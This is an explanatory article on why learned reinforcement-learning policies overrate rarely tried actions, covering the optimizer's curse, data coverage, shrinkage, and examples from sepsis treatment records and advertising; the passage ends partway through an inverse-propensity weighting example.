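# Overoptimism in learned policies: why rarely tried actions look better than they are

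## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean for it to be overoptimistic?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions, usually many in a row, to get good results in the long run. It produces a policy, which is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. People can write policies by hand, such as a hospital protocol. A learned policy is one that a computer program works out from data, typically by estimating how well each action would turn out and preferring the actions with the best estimates. The policy is overoptimistic when the actions it selects are worth less than those estimates. The error tends to be largest for actions that the data barely cover.

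Medical treatment is a convenient example because several research groups have tried to learn treatment rules from real patient records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive care patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they must repeatedly decide how much of each to give.

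### States, actions, rewards and values

A state is a description of the situation when a decision is made. In the sepsis work, it came from 47 patient features, including vital signs and laboratory results, summarised every four hours. An action is a choice available to the decision-maker. Gottesman and colleagues sorted each of the two treatments into five dose levels, counting "none" as a level, so there were 25 possible actions every four hours. A reward is a number that scores the immediate result of an action. Their reward was zero until the end of the patient's record, then +100 if the patient had survived and −100 if not.

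A treatment may show its effect only days later, so the goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, survival is worth about 51 points at admission instead of 100. In this group of patients 21% died, so the doctors' own treatment had an average return of about 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30.

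The action value, or Q-value, ties these together. It is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following some policy π:

Q^π(s, a) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The definition has to include the policy, because giving fluids now may be a good idea only if someone reduces them tomorrow. Anyone who knew the true action values of the best possible policy could take the highest-valued action in every state, but in practice we only have estimates of those values.

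### Where the data come from

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data. In hospital records, it is the clinicians' treatment habits, which nobody wrote down as probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, approximated it by counting how often clinicians gave each treatment to similar patients. A website that picks its recommendations partly at random can log the exact probabilities.

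In online learning, the program acts, observes what happens, updates its policy and then acts again with the new one. In offline reinforcement learning, it gets a fixed dataset and tries nothing until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the offline route as possibly the only viable one in health care, since it would be unacceptable to let a partly trained policy treat patients. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) distinguishes the two by coverage. An online learner produces its own coverage by exploring, while an offline learner has only the coverage provided by the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data.

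### Coverage and distributional shift

Coverage is how well the data represent the actions a given policy would choose and the states it would reach. It depends on both the dataset and the policy. A million records of doctors giving high doses cover the policy "give high doses" very well but don't cover the policy "withhold treatment" at all.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a standard measure of how well the data cover a new policy. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often the new policy would produce it by how often it occurs in the data, and they keep the largest ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the data look much like what the new policy would generate. A ratio of 250 means that the policy would routinely do something that makes up one record in 250, and the ratio is infinite if the policy would do something that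 never appears in the data. For one standard way of estimating a policy's value, their bound on the error grows with the square root of this ratio, so a policy with a ratio a hundred times larger needs about a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee.

Distributional shift is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy would produce. Improvement requires some shift, because a policy that copied the clinicians exactly would do no better than they did. For example, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model trained on 21,065 patients. On 6,928 other patients, its recommendations matched the original clinicians' decisions 67.6% of the time for fluid volume and 90.5% of the time for vasopressors. Its estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence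 interval 1.22 to 4.61). All of that gain has to come from the minority of decisions on which the model and the clinicians differed, so the estimate is only as reliable as the records' coverage of those decisions.

A policy that chooses different actions from those in the records will also reach different states. If it gives less fluid on Monday, it will meet patients on Tuesday in conditions that the records seldom contain. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a result about imitation, in a setting that ought to be easy. The training data label every recorded state with the correct action, and the learned policy errs on only a small fraction ε of states like the recorded ones. Even so, over H steps, the best available upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows like H²ε. If the learner can also collect correct labels in the states that its own policy reaches, the bound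 improves to Hε. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the bounds are roughly 4 mistakes and 0.2 mistakes, ignoring a constant. The first bound grows with the square of H because one mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar states, where the 1% error rate no longer applies and mistakes can continue to the end.

### Estimate, then maximise

The most direct way to learn a policy from data is to estimate the value of each action, then choose the action with the highest estimate. This is greedy policy learning, and its defining feature is that it ignores how uncertain each estimate is. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a real case, a version of the AI Clinician sepsis treatment model that was trained on 18,143 patients and takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

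Suppose a hospital has records on two treatments for the same illness, given to equally ill groups of patients. It gave treatment A to 1,000 patients, of whom 700 recovered, and treatment B to 4 patients, all of whom recovered. There is only one decision, and the reward is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so a treatment's value is its recovery rate. The estimates are 70% for A and 100% for B. The greedy rule picks B because it compares only these estimates, not the number of patients behind each one.

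B might really be better, but four recoveries out of four are only weak evidence for that. A 95% confidence interval for B's true recovery rate runs from about 40% to 100%, against 67% to 73% for A. Suppose B in fact cures only half of those who take it. There is still about a 31% chance that three or four of the four patients recover. Either result beats A's 70% and would lead a hospital in this position to switch to a clearly worse treatment. The coverage ratio in these records is just over 1 for the policy "always give A" and 251 for "always give B".

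*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about whole policies. When the data cover a good policy thoroughly and a worse one only a little, the estimate for the worse one varies so much that it has a considerable chance of being higher than the estimate for the good one.

Something like this seems to have happened with the sepsis records. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the estimates for aggressive treatment were low and well supported. The records contained almost no cases of minimal treatment that could have lowered its estimate. This explanation is plausible, though thin data may not be the only cause.

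Zhang and colleagues restricted their program to treatments that clinicians had commonly given to similar patients, but two of their three learned policies still recommended no treatment for the patients with the most severe low blood pressure. Their explanation is that those patients mostly fare badly regardless of treatment.

The assumption that the two groups were equally ill also fails in real records. Sicker patients get stronger treatment and die more often, so comparing death rates directly can make a helpful treatment look harmful. This problem, called confounding, is separate from overoptimism, and data on more patients of the same kind would not fix it.

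### Disappointment and regret

Suppose again that B's true recovery rate is 50% and the hospital adopts it. Two things have gone wrong, and they differ in size:

- Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen action minus its true value. Here it is 100 − 50 = 50 points.
- Regret is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the chosen one. Here it is 70 − 50 = 20 points.

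Disappointment and regret can each occur alone. If B's true rate were 80%, the hospital would be disappointed by 20 points but would still have made the right choice. If the hospital were instead choosing between A and a third treatment that cures 90% of patients but cured only two of the three who received it, the greedy rule would pick A. A would deliver its 70% as expected, so there would be no disappointment, but the regret would be 20 points.

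Jin and colleagues connect the two with a piece of bookkeeping. For the hospital that chose B, it reads:

regret = (true A − estimated A) + (estimated A − estimated B) + (estimated B − true B)

20 = (70 − 70) + (70 − 100) + (100 − 50)

The last bracket is the disappointment. The middle one cannot be positive, because the greedy rule chose the action with the highest estimate. So regret is at most the disappointment plus any underestimate of the best action. If every estimate is within 5 points of the truth, regret cannot exceed 10. But this bound holds only if every estimate is that accurate, including those for actions nobody would want to take, because a single large enough overestimate will make the rule choose a poor action.

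Disappointment is the more predictable of the two. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. In an extreme case from the sepsis work, a model that Gottesman and colleagues built from the records put the value of a learned policy as high as 70, on the scale where the doctors' treatment scored 30. A score of 50 would mean that no patient died, and a score of 70 would also require patients to leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

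Yet a high estimate does not by itself lead to a bad choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016), a study of overestimation in the widely used Q-learning algorithm, points out that raising all action values by the same amount preserves the preferences among them. Suppose the true rates are 70% for A and 50% for B, and both estimates are 10 points too high. The estimates are then 80% and 60%, and the greedy rule still picks A, although the hospital's result will be 10 points below the estimate. To reverse the choice, B's error has to exceed A's by more than the 20-point difference in their true rates. Unequal errors can therefore make the policy worse, and unequal coverage readily produces such errors. Equal errors can still mislead a hospital that compares the inflated estimate with the measured results of its current practice when deciding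 whether to adopt the policy.

### Optimism as a way of exploring

Reinforcement learning also uses optimism on purpose. Under the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, an online learner adds a bonus to its estimates for rarely tried actions, so that it will try them and find out how good they are. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of a learner that has taken one action very often and another only once. The first action has the highest estimate and the second gave a poorer result, but the second estimate is far less certain, so the bonus tilts the choice towards the second action.

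The bonus is a separate, visible quantity that is large where data are scarce and shrinks as they accumulate. In greedy learning, as in the hospital's mistake, the excess is part of the estimate itself, and nothing marks it as doubtful. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the result "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

An online learner can correct an overestimate by acting on it. Suppose it gives B to the next 100 patients and 50 recover. Its estimate for B falls from 100% to 54 out of 104, or 52%, and it goes back to A. But about 20 fewer patients recovered than if everyone had been given A, which is why hospitals are reluctant to learn this way. An offline learner avoids this harm during training, but its estimate for B stays at 100% until someone puts the policy into use.

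## Why does picking the highest estimate make that estimate too high?

Four recoveries out of four gave the hospital a noisy but unbiased estimate of treatment B's recovery rate. If the hospital repeated the trial many times, with four new patients each time, the results would average out to B's true rate. Choosing the highest estimate introduces the bias, because an option is more likely to come out on top when its error is positive. The winners' errors therefore average above zero, even though the errors of all the options together average zero. This happens even in the simplest case, where every option has the same amount of data.

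### The proof

Suppose there are n options, and option i has a true value μᵢ and an unbiased estimate Vᵢ. Call the option with the highest estimate w, for winner, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short version of Smith and Winkler's proof:

1. V_w ≥ V_b, because the winner has the highest estimate of all.
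2. V_b averages μ_b, because it is unbiased. So V_w averages at least μ_b, which means that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value.
3. μ_b ≥ μ_w, because b is truly the best. So V_w also averages at least as much as μ_w, the true value of the option chosen.

The second step works for b because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the data, so the estimate for b stays unbiased. The step would fail for w because the errors in the data affect which option has the highest estimate. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent of each other.

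Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, worked out when the inequality in the second step is strict. The highest estimate equals the highest true value on average only if the truly best option is certain to have the highest estimate. If several options tie for best, they must all be certain to share it. Any chance that another option's estimate exceeds the best one's makes the average too high, and in practice there is nearly always such a chance.

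*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives the same inequality from Jensen's inequality, the result that the average of a convex function is at least the function evaluated at the average. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

It helps to split the disappointment in two:

V_w − μ_w = (V_w − μ_b) + (μ_b − μ_w)

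The first bracket is how far the highest estimate exceeds the highest true value, and the second is the regret. Both average zero or more, so the average disappointment is at least as large as either average.

### Three options that are all worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each truly worth 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All three estimates fall below zero one time in eight, so the highest estimate is too high seven times in eight. Its average is 0.85.

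That figure follows from the fact that the highest of n estimates is below x only if all n are. The probability of this is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single estimate is below x. For n = 3, the mean of this distribution is 3/(2√π), or 0.846. The overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the estimates. If a hospital tries three treatments on 100 patients each, and each treatment truly cures half of them, then each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the treatment with the highest estimate will seem to cure about 54% on average.

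The excess grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. Smith and Winkler give values for up to 10 options, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives methods for larger numbers. In units of one standard deviation:

| Number of equally good options | Average excess of the winner | Upper bound, √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
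| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The bound in the last column has a short proof, which *QSIM* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, sets out. Write Z for a standard normal error and M for the largest of n such errors. For any positive number t,

exp(t × average of M) ≤ average of exp(tM) ≤ n × exp(t²/2)

The first step uses Jensen's inequality again, since the exponential is convex. The second holds because exp(tM) is one of the n positive numbers exp(tZ), so it cannot exceed their sum, and each of them has mean exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the mean of M is at most (ln n)/t + t/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln n), which gives the bound √(2 ln n). In a team, each option is a combination of everyone's actions, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 options, and the bound is 4.8 standard deviations.

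The slow growth depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. Van Hasselt quotes a bound for errors of any shape. For n options with equal noise, it is √(n − 1) standard deviations, or 9.9 for 100 options. Errors that are usually tiny and occasionally enormous can therefore inflate the highest estimate much more than the table suggests.

Adding options also increases the overestimate more when they share a fixed amount of data. Van Hasselt simulated 100,000 visitors to a website that showed each advertisement equally often, with a true click rate of 50% for every advertisement. With 1,000 advertisements, the highest estimated click rate was more than 15 percentage points too high. The table predicts about the same, because 100 visitors per advertisement give a standard deviation of 5 points, and 3.24 × 5 is about 16. With 10 advertisements and the same 100,000 visitors, the predicted overestimate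 is only 0.8 points.

### When the options really differ

Disappointment is greatest when all options have the same true value, because errors alone then determine which one is picked. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with standard normal errors. As Δ grows, the best option is picked more often and disappointment shrinks, because the estimate for an option that is always picked is unbiased.

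The disappointment figures in Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper are wrong because the simulation model behind them contained an error. The true disappointment is larger and falls more slowly. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007, but Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reprint the old numbers.

| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected |
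|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction doesn't describe the error in the model any further, but we can probably infer it from the numbers. To within about 0.01, the old figures equal the highest estimate minus the true value of the *best* option, when they should have used the true value of the *chosen* option. They therefore leave out the regret, which is the difference between those two true values. At a separation of 1.0, the excess over the best option's true value is 0.22 and the average regret is 0.32, which add up to 0.54.

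The gap between the two columns shows how regret changes with the separation between the options. When the options are equally good, disappointment is greatest, but regret is zero because no choice can be a mistake. Regret peaks at about a third of a standard deviation when the separation is around 0.8, then declines as mistakes become rare.

Someone deciding whether to adopt the winner needs to know the disappointment. For a learning algorithm that uses its highest estimate in place of the best action's true value, the relevant error is the excess, which is smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* measures the excess, which shrinks sharply once the best action is far enough ahead that noise rarely changes the winner.

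The size of the overestimate also depends on how the errors are correlated. Take two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the winner's error averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. That average falls to zero if the errors are always the same and rises to 1 if they are always opposite. Smith and Winkler expected positive correlation to be common in practice, because analysts often reuse an assumption across options. For example, several plans for developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil it holds. When errors are positively correlated, the figures for independent errors would overstate the disappointment.

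### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Oil companies encountered a version of this problem first. When several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably overvalued the tract, which is known as the winner's curse. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), described it in 1971 in "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations". According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to prevent a repeat of a lease sale in which Arco had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. *On Competitive Bidding* later built a formal model of such sales, which supported the engineers' hypothesis and extended it to more general conditions.

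The economist Richard Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning off a jar of coins as a classroom demonstration. Very probably, the average bid will be below the value of the coins and the winning bid will be above it. The jar is worth the same to everyone, so the auction is like the case of equal true values, where the excess is largest.

An auction has many bidders with one estimate each, but the optimizer's curse can affect a single decision-maker with several estimates. In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March studied the gap between what decision-makers expect and what they get, which they called "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler adopted that term, named the curse, and argued that their field, decision analysis, underappreciated it. They also suggested that it may explain some of executives' scepticism about analysts' recommendations. Van Hasselt notes that researchers in several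 fields have found the same bias independently.

### Pulling the estimates back

To correct the overestimate, Smith and Winkler treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior distribution. The prior describes how we expect the true values of such options to be spread before we look at the estimates.

Suppose the true values have a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate V equals the true value μ plus normal noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two probability densities. The logarithm of their product is, apart from a constant,

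−(μ − m)²/(2τ²) − (V − μ)²/(2σ²)

This is quadratic in μ, so the posterior distribution (the distribution of the true value, given the estimate) is normal too, and its mean is where the expression is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The correction, called shrinkage, therefore moves each estimate towards the prior mean by a fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the distance, which is the noise's share of the total variance. An estimate with no noise stays where it is, and one whose noise variance equals the variance of the true values moves halfway.

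If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the average disappointment. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but a decision-maker knows only the estimates. The corrected estimate is right on average given those estimates. Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate uses no further information, so it introduces no bias, and the chosen option will on average be worth its corrected estimate. A lower confidence bound, by contrast, is deliberately set low.

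Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, checks this by simulating sets of ten drug candidates. The true effects had variance 1 and the noise had variance 4, so the formula multiplies each result by one fifth. Senn picked a random candidate from each of 500 sets, and the candidate with the best result from each of another 500. The slope of true effect against observed result was 0.19 for the random candidates and 0.20 for those with the best results. An observed result of 5 therefore suggests a true effect of about 1, whether someone picked the candidate at random or because it had the best result of the ten.

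The disappointment grows with the number of options, even though the formula doesn't include that number. This is because the highest estimate tends to be more extreme when there are more options, and the correction is proportional to how extreme it is. With Senn's variances, the highest estimate averages 3.4 among 10 candidates and 5.6 among 100. Shrinkage lowers it by an average of 2.8 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

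When all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean leaves their order unchanged, so the decision-maker picks the same option but expects less from it. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, likewise describes the curse as a problem with the estimate rather than the choice. But when some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option ranks first.

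### Where does the prior come from?

The Bayesian remedy depends on the prior being right, which is a lot to assume. Ben-Haim objects to it for this reason, asking where a decision-maker would get the necessary distributions. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post recommending Smith and Winkler's method, complains that the adjusted figures still depend on prior estimates and could hide old mistakes. Ben-Haim prefers to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still reach it. This requires no prior, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

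A wrong prior can leave much of the bias in place. Van Hasselt gives an example with two options that each succeed half the time and are each tried twice. Even with a prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the estimate of the better option's success rate averages 0.66, when the truth is 0.5. The prior causes this overestimate because the larger of two rates picked at random from that range averages two thirds before any data arrive.

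Assumptions can't be avoided altogether. As van Hasselt explains, for normal errors and many other kinds, no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased for every possible set of true values. Shrinkage is right only on average across the sets of true values that the prior describes, and it will be wrong for particular options, sometimes badly. With Senn's variances, a drug candidate with a true effect of 3 would have a corrected estimate of only 0.6 on average. The prior allows for this, since it implies that only about one candidate in 700 is that good.

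The usual reply to the objection is to learn the prior from the options themselves. Suppose a company has results for 100 drug candidates and knows from the number of tests that the noise variance is 4. If the results vary with a variance of 5, the true effects have a variance of about 1, and the company can keep one fifth of each result without having to guess the prior. A model that treats the options as draws from a common distribution and also estimates that distribution is called hierarchical. Smith and Winkler's paper uses this approach, and so does one that Gelman published a year later with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, as Gelman pointed out in the 2026 post.

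Gelman and colleagues came to the problem independently, through decision trees in which someone picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations and then averages the estimated payoffs. Averaging doesn't cancel the error. If the two options are always equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option looks 0.56 too good on average, and so does the whole tree, however many situations it covers. A learned policy has the same structure, with one choice in each state. The 2007 paper tested two corrections in simulations: hierarchical Bayes, and the parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial data from a fitted model to measure how far the naive estimate overshoots.

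Learning the prior works much less well with few options. If the company had only three candidates, the variance of their results would be below 4 more than half the time, which would make the estimated variance of the true effects negative. Even with 100 candidates, this would happen about 7% of the time. Empirical Bayes, which plugs in the estimated prior, ignores this uncertainty. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, criticise it for using the same data twice and for giving measures of uncertainty that differ from those of a full hierarchical model. A full model puts a further prior on m and τ² and averages over their plausible values.

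That further prior can change the corrected estimate considerably. Senn considers a group of chemically related compounds in which the best result is 3, the others average 1 and the noise variance is ½. The prior for any single compound has mean 0 and variance 1, which alone would shrink the best result from 3 to 2. But some of that variance may be between chemical groups and the rest between compounds within a group. With 100 compounds, the corrected estimate is about 1.0 if all the variance is between groups, 2.0 if half of it is, and 2.2 if a quarter of it is. Senn calls this dependence on the prior disturbing.

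It is less disturbing with 100 compounds, because the scatter of their results would show roughly how much compounds in the group vary. With only two compounds, the corrected estimate covers a narrower range, from 1.6 to about 2.0, but two results give almost no indication of where in that range it belongs. The hierarchical reply is therefore strongest for someone choosing among many comparable options. Someone with a few unusual options still has to rely on judgement about the prior.

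## Why are rarely tried actions the ones most overrated?

An action's estimated value is usually the average of its results so far, and an average of a few results is noisier than an average of many. Suppose the results are independent and each has standard deviation σ. The sum of n results has variance nσ², so their average has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n. Quadrupling the number of trials therefore halves the typical error. For a treatment that cures half of all patients, σ is 50 percentage points, so the estimated cure rate has a standard deviation of 25 points after 4 patients, 5 points after 100 and half a point after 10,000.

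Suppose a hospital has twenty treatments that all cure 50% of patients. It has given ten of them to 10,000 patients each and the other ten to only 100 patients each. One of the less-tested treatments will have the highest estimated cure rate more than 99% of the time, because their estimates vary ten times as widely. Even if the less-tested treatments truly cured only 45%, one of them would still have the highest estimate about three-quarters of the time.

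Rarely tried actions are also overestimated by more when they have the highest estimate. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but one has been tested on 100 patients and the other on 10,000. Each has about an even chance of getting the higher estimate. When the treatment with 100 patients gets it, its estimate is about 4 points too high on average. When the other treatment does, its estimate is about 0.04 points too high on average. For normal errors, the ratio of these two figures equals the ratio of the estimates' variances, which is 100 here, rather than the ratio of their standard deviations, which is 10.

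### Overrated when chosen, but not on average

Estimates for rare actions are still right on average, but the greedy rule tends to choose the actions whose estimates are too high and ignore those whose estimates are too low. The chosen actions therefore tend to do worse than predicted. The rule also misses good actions that were underestimated, which is harder to notice because nobody sees how a rejected action would have done.

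When the learner also controls the data collection, its estimates can even be too low on average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens to averages, under certain natural conditions, when earlier results affect what gets tried next. For example, suppose a hospital gives a new treatment to one patient, and to a second only if the first recovers. If the true cure rate is 50%, the estimate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. The average is too low because the hospital treats a second patient, whose result may correct the estimate, only after a success.

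Smith and Winkler's proof of the optimizer's curse assumes unbiased estimates, so it doesn't cover data like these, but the highest estimate can still be much too high. If the hospital tested 100 such treatments this way, about 25 would have a perfect record.

### A thousand actions

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a seemingly easy example in which the greedy rule chooses the wrong action almost every time. Each of 1,000 actions either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). The first action succeeds 99% of the time, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 each succeed 1% of the time, and the data contain one trial of each.

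The first action's estimate will be very close to 99%. It would reach 100% only if all 10,000 trials succeeded, which has a probability of 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A bad action's estimate is 100% if its single trial happened to succeed. The chance that all 999 failed is 0.99^999, or about 0.00004. So the chance that at least one bad action has a perfect record is

1 − 0.99^999 ≈ 0.99996

The greedy rule picks the good action in only about one in 23,000 datasets. In the rest, it picks an action with an estimated value of 100% and a true value of 1%, so the disappointment is 99 points and the regret is 98 points.

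The bad actions' estimates are still right on average. In a typical dataset, about 10 of the 999 bad actions have an estimate of 100%, which is 99 points too high, and the other 989 have an estimate of 0%, which is 1 point too low. These errors cancel almost exactly, but the greedy rule picks one of the 10 overestimated actions.

With one more trial of each bad action, a bad action would need two successes out of two to look better than the good one, and the chance that any of the 999 does so is about 9.5%. With two more trials of each, about 2,000 in total, the chance falls to about 0.1%. More trials of the good action wouldn't help, because its estimate is already accurate. The example therefore depends on a very lopsided dataset. Two more trials per bad action are enough here because the good action is so much better than the others. Telling apart actions whose true values are close would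 take many more.

The failure can also occur with far fewer than a thousand actions and with more likely successes. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an example in which the best action always gives a reward of ½, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain one trial each of ten inferior actions, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them looks better than the best action. The paper also proves that for any dataset size of 500 or more records, there is a problem in which the best action is expected to supply over 90% of the data, yet the greedy rule has an average regret of nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem may differ with the dataset size, so more data could still help on any given problem.

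Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with five actions. When the best action made up 90% of the data and the second-best only 1%, the greedy rule often failed to choose the best one. When each action accounted for 20%, the greedy rule did about as well as a rule that penalises uncertain estimates.

### One bad overestimate is enough

Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound on the regret of anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate:

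regret ≤ min over x of [(true best − true x) + (true x − estimated x)] + max over x of (estimated x − true x)

Here x stands for any available option, and "true best" is the true value of the best one. The proof extends the bookkeeping that Jin and colleagues use. For any option x,

regret = (true best − estimated x) + (estimated x − estimated chosen) + (estimated chosen − true chosen)

The first bracket is the expression in square brackets in the bound. As before, the middle bracket cannot be positive, and the last is at most the largest overestimate of any option. This holds for every x, so we can choose the x that makes the first bracket smallest.

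The first part of the bound is small if at least one good option has an estimate that isn't much too low, even if every other estimate is far too low. For example, if the best treatment cures 99% of patients but has an estimate of 0%, and another cures 95% and has an estimate of 95%, the first part is only 4 points. The second part is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. In the thousand-action problem, the first part is close to zero because the good action has an accurate estimate, but the second part is 99 points because of the lucky actions. The actual regret is 98 points.

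If every estimate is 10 points too high, the first part is −10 and the second is +10, so the bound is zero. This is expected, because equal errors leave the choice unchanged.

The bound is tight, which means that in some cases the regret is as large as the bound allows. Take two options with true values of 0 and 1 that both have an estimate of 1. A learner that breaks the tie by picking the worthless option has a regret of 1, and the bound is also 1. (The paper's appendix breaks the tie in favour of the better option, which must be a slip, since the regret would then be 0.)

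### Why a policy is like one action among very many

Choosing a policy is much like choosing one action from an enormous set. Buckman and colleagues use this comparison to defend their example of a thousand actions with one trial each, which they admit may seem contrived. If a policy picks one of A actions in each of S states, there are A^S possible policies. With the 25 dose combinations from the sepsis work and only 10 kinds of patient, there are 25¹⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion, too many for any dataset to contain a separate trial of each.

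The comparison isn't exact, because policies share data. Two policies that differ only in how they treat one kind of patient will have very similar estimates, so 95 trillion policies don't provide 95 trillion independent chances of an overestimate. But sharing data reduces the overoptimism less than one might expect. Suppose all the doses are equally good, the 10 kinds of patient are equally common, and each of the 250 estimates has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The best-looking of 25 doses seems about 1.97σ too good, and so does the greedy policy, which picks the best-looking dose for each kind of patient. The estimate for any single policy averages ten errors, so its standard deviation is only σ/√10, and the greedy policy's excess is about 6.2 of these standard deviations. If all 95 trillion estimates were independent, the √(2 ln n) upper bound would be 8.0.

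Coverage is even harder to achieve when decisions come in sequence. Jiang and Xie describe a problem in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. Three dosing decisions in a row, with 25 options each, would give 25³, or 15,625, sequences. However someone collects the data, at least one sequence must account for no more than one in 15,625 of the records at the last step. Coverage is much easier when different sequences lead back to the same few states, because records from one sequence then help to evaluate the others.

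Buckman and colleagues expect greedy learning to come close to its worst case on most real problems. They reason that bad policies usually far outnumber good ones, and that most policies have uncertain estimates because there are so many states and data are hard to collect. Some of the uncertain policies will therefore look excellent by luck, and most of those will be bad. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and it would be weaker in a problem where most policies are about equally good.

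One test used a grid of 8 by 8 squares with four possible moves from each. Even this toy problem has 4⁶⁴ policies, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In one experiment the learner had 2,000 recorded moves, from policies that ranged from random to optimal. Greedy learning did well with data from random behaviour and poorly with data from an optimal policy, even though the optimal data contained many examples of what to do. Part of the failure probably arose because the program assigned random rewards between 0 and 1 to moves that never appeared in the data, which would have made some of them look attractive.

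### Weighting each result by how unlikely it was

So far each action's estimate has been a plain average of its own results. Many methods instead estimate the value of a whole policy directly from data that another policy produced. Inverse-propensity weighting does this by dividing each outcome by the probability that the behaviour policy would take that action in that situation. (This probability is called the propensity.) For T records, the estimated value of a policy π is

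(1/T) × sum of (outcome ÷ propensity), over the records in which the action was the one π would choose

An action with a propensity of 1% appears in about one record in a hundred, so multiplying its results by 100 makes up for the missing records. The estimate is unbiased if every action that π might choose has a propensity above zero.

Suppose a website shows each visitor advertisement A with probability 99% and B with probability 1%. A's true click rate is 10% and B's is 5%. Out of 100 visitors, 99 see A and 10 of them click. One visitor sees B, and clicks. The estimates are:

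- Always show A: (1/100) × 10 ÷ 0.99 = 10.1%
- Always show B: (1/100) × 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100%

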